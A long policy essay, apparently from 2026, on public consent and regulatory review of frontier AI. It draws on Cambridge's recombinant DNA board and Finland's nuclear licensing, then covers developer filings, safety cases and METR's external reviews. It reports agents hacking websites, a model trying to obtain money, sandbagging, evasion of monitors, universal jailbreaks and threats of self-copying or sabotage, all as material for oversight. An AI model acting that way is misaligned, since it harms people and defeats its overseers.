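In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists disagreed about whether the modified bacteria could escape and make people ill. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency that funds medical research, had ranked experiments by the physical containment they needed, from P1 to P4. Harvard's laboratory would be P3. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes how the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up the issue after a secretary noticed a newspaper article about it. The city then reached a decision in five steps:

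1. The city council held public hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976. At the second, it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later added another three months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts.
2. On 6 August, the city manager appointed a review board of residents. In a letter to the council, the City of Cambridge (1976) explained why he had not chosen scientists: they were the people in dispute, and few of those who understood the subject had an open mind about it. He also rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents, who would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members.
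3. The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. It could hire consultants and ask for laboratory designs and reports from the universities' own safety committees.
4. On 21 December, it recommended that the research go ahead with extra safeguards.
5. On 7 February 1977, the council made the recommendations law by nine votes to none. Even Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, voted in favour, as The Harvard Crimson reported.

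The process took seven and a half months from the first hearing. The board could only advise, but the council gave its advice legal force. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to follow the federal guidelines, train their staff, test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect whether any of these organisms had survived in workers' bodies. A new city committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories. Violations could cost $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The ordinance banned any experiment that needed more containment than the board had considered.

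When companies proposed manufacturing with the technique, the council recalled the board (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*) instead of treating the earlier permission as covering everything that followed. The Boston area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler argues that clear local rules helped by making a sudden public backlash less likely and investment safer. The rules didn't drive the industry away, though Harvard and MIT might well have attracted it without them.

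### Finland's decision-in-principle

Finland made public consent part of its normal licensing process. Under its Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, a company that wanted to build a major nuclear facility first needed a "decision-in-principle" on whether the project was good for society as a whole. The process had five steps:

1. The company applied to the government and published a general description of the project, its safety and its effects on the environment.
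2. The Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) made a preliminary safety assessment. The responsible ministry also held a public hearing and collected comments.
3. The council of the host municipality voted on the project. If it refused, the government could not approve.
4. The government weighed the benefits and harms. It could approve only if nothing suggested that the company would be unable to build the facility safely.
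5. Parliament accepted or rejected an approval but could not amend it.

After approval, the company still needed a construction licence to start building and later an operating licence, which involved much more detailed safety reviews.

In May 1999 the company Posiva applied to bury spent nuclear fuel in the municipality of Eurajoki. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, gave a favourable assessment, and the municipal council voted 20–7 in favour in January 2000. The government approved the project that December, and parliament ratified the decision in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3. Posiva received its construction licence in 2015.

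In 1993 Finland's parliament rejected a new reactor by 107 votes to 90, although the government had approved it. In 2002 it accepted one by 107 to 92. It approved another in 2010, for the company Fennovoima, but the company then chose a Russian design that its application had not covered, so it had to go through the process again. It won a second approval in 2014. Fennovoima cancelled the Russian contract in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

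The Finnish process comes closer than any of the American proposals to a decision on a whole plan. Under a similar law for AI, a safety agency could assess a developer's strategy for the next few years, and a legislature could decide whether the strategy's purpose justified the risk. The agency would then license individual steps, and the developer would have to return to the legislature for any major change of strategy. But the Finnish process had an advantage, because a reactor stays in one place and its design changes slowly.

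### Objections and replies

The Cambridge board suggests that ordinary citizens can understand the evidence, which many people doubt. None of its members had done biological research, though they included a structural engineer and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. The Harvard Crimson reported that the biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work. But the board had an easier task than an AI panel would, since the NIH had already ranked the experiments and described containment for each level. Finland instead had experts assess safety before the politicians voted. The public can decide how much risk is worth taking without being able to find the fault in a safety test, as long as someone independent explains how reliable the test is.

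The objection about speed is stronger. If a developer released four major models a year and each needed a review as long as Cambridge's, two or three reviews would always be under way. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, counts more than 1,000 such processes worldwide but accepts that they are slow, expensive and hard to expand.

Xiyue's *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) offers a good answer by proposing assemblies before and after an urgent decision. An assembly would decide in advance how much risk society should accept and what officials may do in an emergency. Experts would investigate the incident and officials would respond, and an assembly would later judge whether the officials had stayed within the limits. A permanent assembly, like the one that the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*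 recommends for Britain, could also update those limits without starting from nothing. The Cambridge council saved time in another way, by stopping only the riskier experiments while the board was working.

Secrecy is a harder problem than it was in 1976. A leaked laboratory plan would have done little damage then, but an AI panel might need to hear about unrepaired software flaws or a model's help with a biological weapon. In most cases, the panel would need to know how much the model helps an attacker, but not the instructions it gave. American law already lets judges in criminal cases replace some classified evidence with summaries. A safety agency could prepare similar summaries for a panel, and an independent assessor with access to the full file could confirm that they were fair. Officials can also make decisions secretively. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*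 (2026) warned that leaving these choices to governments could mean high-stakes decisions with little public approval.

Developers, politicians or campaigners could also manipulate the public. The Center for AI Safety reports research in which AI models outperformed expert debaters at persuasion, so a developer's own model might be its most effective means of lobbying. Choosing panel members by lot makes it hard to lobby them in advance, but whoever writes the briefing material still has great influence. In the forum on AI agents, academics and non-profit groups checked the material for balance. A control group wouldn't reveal a biased briefing, because its members never see it. Two panels with different organisers and separate briefings would be a better test. Cambridge had less protection against manipulation, because an official chose the board. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists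 who favoured the research had the more polished argument, although the existing data also supported them.

The risk of an AI catastrophe is not concentrated in any obvious community. Residents of Eurajoki, Finland, lived near the planned nuclear waste repository, so it made sense to give them a veto, although the municipality already had two reactors and earned tax from them. A town with a data centre has to live with the noise and the demand for electricity, but a model running there could harm people anywhere. If the town held the veto, it could consent in return for tax revenue while people elsewhere faced most of the danger.

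The Cambridge council could act because Massachusetts cities had broad powers over public health, but the risk extended beyond the city. The chair of Harvard's safety committee told a newspaper that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world". For AI, the closest equivalent to the host community is probably a whole country, with a national panel to give advice and a legislature to hold the veto.

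On the earlier tests, a national panel of several hundred people and a ballot measure would score as follows:

| Test | Deliberative panel | Ballot measure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1 | 0 |
| Incentives | 2 | 2 |
| Independence | 1 | 2 |
| Speed | 0 | 0 |
| Accountability | 1 | 0 |
| Right to impose risk | 1 | 1 |

A citizens' panel and a public vote both score well on incentives because ordinary people share both the benefits and the dangers. The panel loses a point on independence because it relies on its organisers. It gets 1 for accountability because it can publish its reasons, whereas voters don't have to give any.

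### When the people at risk live abroad

A national panel or vote leaves out most of the people a frontier model could harm. A worldwide panel could include them, but it would be hard to give it any power. If a panel of 1,000 people matched the world's population, the United States would have about 40 seats, while China and India together would have about 350. Congress would be unlikely to let such a panel overrule it, and members from countries without free speech might not feel able to disagree with their governments.

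The Living Library lists several less ambitious options, including a global assembly, a series of local dialogues around the world and adding AI to other deliberations already planned. Local dialogues seem the most practical. Panels in ten countries could hear the same evidence in their own languages and answer the same questions about a developer's plan. If nearly all of them rejected a risk that an American panel accepted, the American government would have to explain why it was going ahead. Larger meetings already take place. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the UN's Global Dialogue in 2026 had 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, but that event had no power over any developer.

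Nuclear law offers a more formal model. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country that plans a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border must notify the countries it could affect, give people there a chance to comment and take their comments into account, though those countries can't veto the project. An AI treaty could require the same before a government approves an irreversible step, such as the release of a powerful model's weights. But a published model could affect almost every country, whereas a reactor's neighbours are fairly easy to identify. The government would also have to disclose enough for foreigners to judge the danger without helping hostile states copy the model.

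American voters are fairly open to working with other countries, though they are more open to domestic checks. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55 per cent supported shared international safety standards and 26 per cent opposed them, after reading that such agreements could give foreign governments influence over American companies.

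## What information the decision maker needs

An outside decision maker, whether a regulator or a panel of citizens, would get most of its information from the developer. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. A team led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months reviewing the case and reported its findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case, but they couldn't tell whether the company had used it in any decision. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory staff might connect to it, or whether "internal deployment" meant one laboratory or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. A permission regime can avoid this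 guesswork by specifying in advance what a developer must file.

### The filing list

The list below combines the reviewers' recommendations with questions that arose about frontier models in 2026. A developer should never benefit from leaving something out, so each missing item either counts against the developer or limits what it may do.

| Item | Question it answers | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
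| Scope of the plan | What does the developer want to do, with which system, for whom and until when? | Return the application, because nobody can check a claim about an undefined system |
| Capabilities, and how hard testers tried to draw them out | What could the model do for a skilled user? | Assume that the model has the dangerous ability |
| Safeguards and tests of them | What prevents harm, and how often does it fail? | Give the safeguards no credit |
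| Security of the weights | Who could steal the model? | Assume that a skilled thief can take it and remove its safeguards |
| Internal deployment | What do staff let the model do, and who checks its work? | Allow no internal use beyond testing |
| Incidents and near misses | What has already gone wrong? | Wait for a signed account, even if it reports no incidents |
| Dissent within the company | Which of its own experts disagree, and why? | Interview the safety staff directly |
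| Stopping conditions | What result would make the company stop? | Write the conditions for it, or refuse |
| What happens if rivals proceed | Would a refusal reduce the danger or only move it? | Judge the developer's own risk and ignore its rivals |
| Expected benefits | Who gains, how much, and what would delay cost? | Count the benefits as zero |

The scope should specify the version of the model, its tools, its users, the tasks they may give it and the date when permission ends. The end date matters because developers are trying to build some of the abilities whose absence makes a model safe. DeepMind's case relied partly on Gemini's limited awareness of its own situation, but the reviewers pointed out that such awareness makes a product more useful. A company that wants approval for a whole plan should also say how many generations of models it expects to build and how much of the work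 it will hand over to AI.

A clear scope also stops people from relying on a safety case where it doesn't apply. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot maker that wants a Gemini coding agent to write its software. DeepMind's safety case was of limited help because it covered use inside Google and, on the researchers' reading, only harms above $1 billion, while the robot maker wanted to keep its losses below $10 million.

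Capability tests can easily underestimate a model, because better instructions, extra tools or more attempts might have revealed abilities the testers missed. The developer should therefore file its instructions to the model, the tools it provided, the pass marks and its reasons for choosing them. It should also explain how it checked for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In March 2025, only seven of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* addressed the need to draw out a model's full abilities.

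A newer problem is that models become too capable for the tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of its internal Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The remaining measures gave conflicting results. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, but was only about a month's normal progress ahead on a broader index. A developer could make the model look like a large or small advance by submitting only one of these results.

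The filing should show which safeguards the developer tried and in what order. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety engineers first try to remove a hazard and then reduce whatever danger is left. A developer might remove information about weapons from the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and then add a separate filter. It should report how well each layer worked alone, what risk remained and who accepted that risk. All of these safeguards depend on the security of the model's weights, because a thief could switch the filter off. The developer should also say what kind of attacker it can keep out, how many people can reach the weights, and what happened when it paid experts to try to steal them.

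For internal deployment, the decision maker needs to know which teams use the model, whether it can start training runs or change other models' code, and how much of its work anyone checks. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), roughly half of the text that Anthropic's AI agents processed at one point went through a monitor that read both the requests and the answers. After a second system removed false alarms, about 50 sessions a week reached human reviewers. A decision maker could ask how the company monitored the other half, and whether 50 sessions was a sensible number or just the most its staff could read.

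Incident reports should explain how the company looked for problems as well as what it found. After OpenAI's accidents, Anthropic went back through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. Mowshowitz points out that the company had not noticed them before this review. Three incidents in 141,006 runs sounds rare, but only if the search would have caught every case, and the company had disclosed a fourth by the end of September. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered several questions:

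- which models and what period the runs covered;
- whether there had been other incidents;
- whether anyone had warned the company beforehand;
- how one of its models had tried to obtain money, and how close it had come.

These would be good standard questions for any developer. The last is especially useful because a near miss can reveal a serious weakness before anyone gets hurt.

The developer should also file its safety staff's written objections, without their names if they prefer, and its reply to each. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The developer could also report how many concerns staff raised. Besides the company's anonymous channel, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency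 alert system and a general forum for raising concerns. If a company files no objections while its employees are anonymously telling journalists about their fears, the decision maker should ask why.

A useful stopping condition names a measurement, a limit, a person and a deadline. For example, a company might promise that its head of safety will suspend a service within 24 hours if outsiders get past its weapons filter in more than 1 in 1,000 attempts. Most company frameworks are too vague for a decision maker to enforce in this way.

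A developer that cites its rivals to justify a step needs to estimate both the total risk from that step and how much the step adds to the danger from everyone else. Anthropic's August report covers both, which Mowshowitz approves of. The developer should also say whether it would stop if its rivals did, because if it would go ahead anyway, their behaviour isn't really a reason for the step.

The decision maker needs similar detail about benefits. According to a news item carried by Webull, a share-trading platform, Anthropic concluded that its models still passed its "societal cost-benefit test". To judge that conclusion, a decision maker would need to see the calculations behind it and a comparison with milder options, such as a six-month delay or release to hospitals alone. For Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release, the public would benefit mainly through whatever the company's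 own research produced.

### How a safety case is built

A decision maker could receive all ten items and still not know whether they added up to a safe system. A safety case provides that link. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and the 2024 paper by Buhl and colleagues was among the first to work out how it could apply to frontier AI. They describe four kinds of argument that a developer might make:

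- The model isn't capable of serious harm.
- Controls would prevent the harm.
- The model is trustworthy enough not to cause it.
- Another trusted AI system has checked the model.

They expected developers to begin with the first argument and to lose it as their models improved.

Each claim in a safety case needs an argument, evidence, a list of assumptions and a list of known doubts. The table gives an example for an imaginary Model X, with invented numbers.

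| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon get a useful answer |
| Argument | A filter checks every exchange, and testers have tried to beat it in the ways that an attacker would |
| Evidence | Testers made 3,000 attempts and none succeeded |
| Assumptions | The filter covers all traffic; the testers are as skilled as real attackers; their attempts are independent; the model and filter have not changed since |
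| Known doubts | Nobody has tested attacks that split a request between several accounts |

On these assumptions, the evidence is fairly strong. If 1 in 1,000 requests got through, the chance that 3,000 independent attempts would all fail is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

The evidence would be much weaker if the attempts weren't independent. If the testers had only 30 different ideas and tried 100 small variations of each, they would have run something closer to 30 tests than 3,000. With 30 tests and no successes, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

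The claim would also fail if some traffic skipped the filter. If 2 per cent of dangerous requests did so and all of them got useful answers, the overall rate would be at least 20 times the limit, even if every test result was accurate. In a similar case, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap that lasted eleven months. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous members of the public to want a biological weapon, so the harm may have been small. But more tests of the filter would not have revealed the gap, because the filter was off.

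Even if the claim is true, the model may not be safe. An attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The safety case therefore needs a further claim, backed by its own evidence, that the company will notice and block such an attacker early.

DeepMind's case rested on a flawed argument. It assumed that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm, and concluded that an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm. *Lessons from External Review* gives a counter-example. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. This took no stealth, because an ordinary mistake passed through a trusted channel. The example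 doesn't show that Gemini was dangerous, but it means that poor results on stealth tests can't establish that it was safe.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, found broader weaknesses in the early AI safety cases. One template cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, but included no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Most of the early work also focused on testing the finished model. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because test aircraft didn't crash. The safety case should start before training and continue until the company retires the model.

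The York researchers would also have developers keep a hazard log, a running record of each danger and what the company is doing about it. For Model X, the log might have an entry for traffic that skips the filter, and an engineer who built a new tool for contractors would have to check the tool against it. Someone must also formally accept the risk that remains. They note that Buhl and her co-authors briefly discussed maintaining a safety case over a system's life, so their criticism applies more to how the field developed than to that paper alone.

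There is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents in any industry, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, although most people who use them think they work. Critics say safety cases can give false reassurance. A regulator can reduce that danger by asking its reviewers to try to prove the system unsafe, as the DeepMind reviewers did.

### What each reader needs

A regulator's technical staff need the full evidence, including test scripts, raw results and logs, because their job is to find what the developer missed. A minister needs a brief of a few pages setting out the choices, the likely consequences and any disagreement between experts. The regulator's staff should write it rather than the developer, which would be summarising the case for its own product. The company's board needs a similar brief, along with any written objections and direct access to safety staff, because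 executives otherwise control most of what it hears. A citizens' panel needs a plain statement of what could go wrong, what the experts know and what they are unsure about.

Suppose Model X's developer discovers that 2 per cent of its traffic skipped the filter for ten weeks. The four readers might receive these versions:

- **Regulator:** "None of 3,000 attempts passed the filter. Assuming independent attempts, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent where the filter was running. From 4 March to 13 May, 2 per cent of traffic skipped it. We have searched a tenth of those records and found no misuse. We attach the test scripts, the transcripts and the logs. We have not tested attacks that use several accounts."
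- **Minister:** "The filter works well when it is on, but it was off for 2 per cent of traffic for ten weeks. The company has found no misuse but has searched only a tenth of the records. You can approve the release now, wait two weeks for an outside check, or refuse. We advise waiting, because the delay costs little and the check could reveal other gaps."
- **Board:** "In March, management told us that the filter covered all traffic. It did not. An engineer reported the gap in April, but we heard about it only in mid-May. Before we approve the release, we need to know what delayed her warning and who outside her team has confirmed the repair."
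- **Citizens' panel:** "The company uses a filter to stop people getting help with biological weapons. Testers tried to beat it 3,000 times and failed. But for ten weeks the filter was off for about 1 in every 50 conversations. The company has found no sign that anyone took advantage, but it has not checked most of those conversations. Experts can't say how likely a real attack is."

All four versions mention the gap. The minister's and the panel's versions leave out the statistical limit because neither reader needs it, but leaving out the unchecked records would be misleading.

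A decision maker can read a good brief and still not understand the decision. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision makers also write a personal understanding statement. In it, they separate what they can explain and defend themselves from what they accept on someone else's word, and give their reasons for trusting that person. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. For example, a minister doesn't need to know how the filter recognises a dangerous request, but she does need to know how much traffic it covers before she decides.

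The researchers designed tests of this understanding, such as asking a decision maker to predict how the conclusion would change if one piece of evidence turned out to be wrong. They hadn't yet tried the tests on anyone. Such tests may become more useful as companies use AI to write their safety documents, since a well-organised case is no longer good evidence that anyone at the company understands it.

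### What has to stay secret

In an April 2026 update on its risks, Anthropic said it had removed text from the public version that might help someone misuse a model, or that might reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. The table shows which facts a developer might reasonably withhold and what it could publish instead.

| Secret | Who could exploit it | What the developer can publish |
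|---|---|---|
| Working ways around a safeguard | Attackers | How many testers found, and how long repairs took |
| Weak points in the monitoring of internal models | Attackers, or a future model | How much of the models' work the company monitors |
| Network layout and protection of the weights | Thieves | What kind of attacker the company can keep out, and an outside assessor's opinion |
| Current test questions | Developers who want a model to pass | The subjects, the pass marks and old questions |
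| Training methods | Competitors | The computing power used and the main changes in capability |

Anthropic's August report disclosed that its monitoring missed some of its AI agents' work and could be switched off in simple ways. The company left the details out of the public version to keep them out of search engines and AI training data, where a future model might learn them. rud.is calls this reasonable but a notable gap in transparency. A regulator would need those details to tell whether the weaknesses can be repaired in a day or whether nobody knows how to repair them.

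Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold information from a regulator than from the public. Training methods could be valuable to a rival, but a regulator doesn't sell AI models, and the law can punish officials who leak them. The developer should therefore have to give the regulator everything on the list and argue only about what the public can see.

Reviewers cleared to see confidential material can make up for some of what is withheld from the public. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to point out where this private material had affected its conclusions.

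A reviewer can also tell the public how much the withheld information matters to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins by stating that, except where noted, none of the information the companies had redacted was important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement reveals no secrets, though the public has to trust the reviewer.

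Anthropic's policy now requires the company to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports. According to Webull, the policy also lets the company divide the unredacted material among several reviewers. This limits the damage from a leak but makes contradictions harder to find. In the Model X example, one reviewer might see the perfect test results while another saw the traffic records, and neither would realise that the filter had missed 2 per cent of the traffic, so at least one cleared reviewer should see the whole file.

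Outsiders who can't see the evidence for an approval can still learn what it means from published criteria, as well as from independently checked summaries like those suggested for citizens' panels. If people know that a model must resist 3,000 attempts by skilled testers, they can argue about whether that is enough. The American framework of August 2026 is unpublished, so it gives outsiders no such standard to discuss.

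### What no filing can supply

No developer can yet give a well-founded probability for a rare catastrophe. The sketch by Buhl and her co-authors set a limit of one in ten million a year. A company would need about 30 million years of trouble-free operation to be 95 per cent confident, on that evidence alone, that it met the limit. Running thousands of copies at once wouldn't solve the problem, because they share the same flaws and might all fail in the same rare situation. *Lessons from External Review* notes that even in conventional safety-critical industries, no known method can demonstrate failure rates of around one in a billion just by testing a system from the outside. Engineers there also rely on their knowledge of how the system works, and nobody understands a frontier model that well.

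Anthropic's August report avoids false precision by using words instead of numbers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the report treats the risk from each type of misalignment as the product of three factors: the chance that it exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. For a serious hidden fault that affects a model's behaviour in many situations, the post finds that the report rates the first factor "very low" and the third "somewhat low", but doesn't rate the second.

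It's hard to base a decision on phrases like "very low" and "somewhat low". If one reader takes them to mean 1 in 1,000 and 40 per cent, and another takes them to mean 1 in 100,000 and 10 per cent, their combined estimates differ by a factor of 400, even before they consider the size of the harm. A single number from the company wouldn't help much, because the company would have to guess. It would be more honest to give a range, explain each end, and name any experts who would put the risk outside it.

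Tests also can't show why a model failed. The DeepMind reviewers point out that a model might fail a test of situational awareness because it lacks that awareness, or because it has it and chose not to act on it, and the results would look the same. Research on the inner workings of models may eventually distinguish the two cases, but a developer can't submit that evidence today.

A developer also cannot prove that it has thought of every danger. Anthropic's report examines eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. Mowshowitz considers the list useful but insufficient, because it concentrates on deliberate harm, whereas much of the damage in OpenAI's accidents was incidental. A developer can file a list of every danger it considered, including those it dismissed and why, and reviewers can add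 their own. The decision maker will still have to allow for dangers that nobody has listed.

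## Checking the developer's evidence

A developer can file every item on the list and still be wrong, or describe its results more favourably than the evidence supports, so someone else has to check the file before a decision maker relies on it. METR did some of the most detailed public checking of 2026, and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a good guide to how such checks are done.

### A review in six steps

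The reviewer first makes sure that the developer's evidence is complete, because a reviewer who sees only the finished report can't tell what the company left out. For Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For the February 2026 report, METR also saw the questions from a staff survey and results from the company's internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research.

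The next step is to repeat the tests and calculations that the conclusion most depends on. For example, Anthropic used a survey to support its claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". The sample was also too small, and the answer options too coarse, for the survey to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

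Some tests are too expensive for most outsiders to repeat. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained them to be as dangerous as possible, to see what an attacker could achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to do that. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside assessors instead spent several weeks examining the company's methods and records. OpenAI changed the final tests in response to their advice and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected. Reviewers can find a bad method this way, but they have to trust the recorded results. To check those results, they could pick a few runs at random and watch the company repeat them.

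Third, the reviewer runs tests that the developer didn't think of. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Both companies had built these systems to catch misbehaving models, so the weaknesses are directly relevant to any claim that monitoring makes internal use safe.

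Britain's AI Security Institute measures how long it takes to defeat a safeguard. In a December 2025 report on AI trends, it said its testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that works on a wide range of forbidden questions, for every system they had tested. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. A time is more useful to a decision maker than a pass or fail, because it shows whether the safeguard would stop a casual attacker or only delay a determined one. Models often identify a situation as a likely test and may behave differently as a result, so good results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

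Fourth, the reviewer interviews staff. The people who operate a safeguard may know about exceptions that the people who wrote the safety case have never heard of. The reviewer should choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present.

Fifth, the reviewer looks for ways the argument could fail even if all the evidence is accurate. Anthropic's February argument focused on whether a model could fully automate research. METR pointed out that a model could speed up research substantially, and so contribute to the same danger, long before it could fully automate it.

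Finally, the reviewer reports any disagreement, judging the developer's conclusion separately from the evidence for it. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the February report, including its own tests. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR also published two reviews, one of the report as first received and one that allowed for Anthropic's expected corrections, and recommended that readers use the first. If readers relied on the second, a company could correct its mistakes after the review and appear never to have made them.

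### What METR found in November

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling in the speed of progress is one of the company's thresholds for stronger safeguards. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this wording with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

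METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) found that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR published its own estimate the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

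| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| How fast have Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests grown since October 2025, compared with before? | 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| How much does the answer depend on choices in the analysis? | It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 |
| What if the calculation includes every developer's models? | 1.4 times as fast |
| How much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80%, a guess with substantial uncertainty |

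Even with this much access, METR couldn't establish whether the true figure was above or below two. That counts against the August wording, since "not yet" sounds much more certain than the evidence was. It also shows a weakness in the threshold. If the best available measurement runs from 1.5 to 2.8, somebody has to decide in advance whether such a range triggers a safeguard set at two. Anthropic's policy partly avoids this problem by also counting an expected doubling. Five days after METR's review, the company announced that it had met the threshold on that basis. The timing suggests that METR had some influence, but doesn't prove it.

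The public can check only part of METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

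Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace might help its rivals do the same. But a company trying to protect its commercial lead would give the same reason, and only someone who has seen the redacted passages can judge the redactions. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. A law could make such access routine by giving the regulator every review unredacted and letting an official, rather than the developer, settle disputes about what the public may see.

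### Government institutes and hired assessors

Government institutes don't depend on developers for their income, and they can compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence about real attackers. But developers in the United States and Britain have mostly given them access voluntarily, so an institute may worry that publishing harsh findings will lose it access to the next model. CAISI, the American institute, is also small and close to the White House.

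Assessors hired by the developer are easier to arrange, and can be very specialised. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results, but an assessor who hopes for more work still has a reason to soften criticism. Under one of the contract extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025, the assessor must get written approval before publishing anything, and the company's confidential information includes whatever an unreleased model produces. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors have published reports after such reviews, but the approval requirement still allows the company to block a report it dislikes.

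Both types of checker usually arrived late in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier. A misaligned model still in internal use might also sabotage its successor. And many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't learn about these by questioning the model.

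### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside the developer, with access to its staff and systems, but answers to another organisation. In September 2026 Amodei promised stronger outside assessment, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. The two companies have interpreted embedded assessment quite differently.

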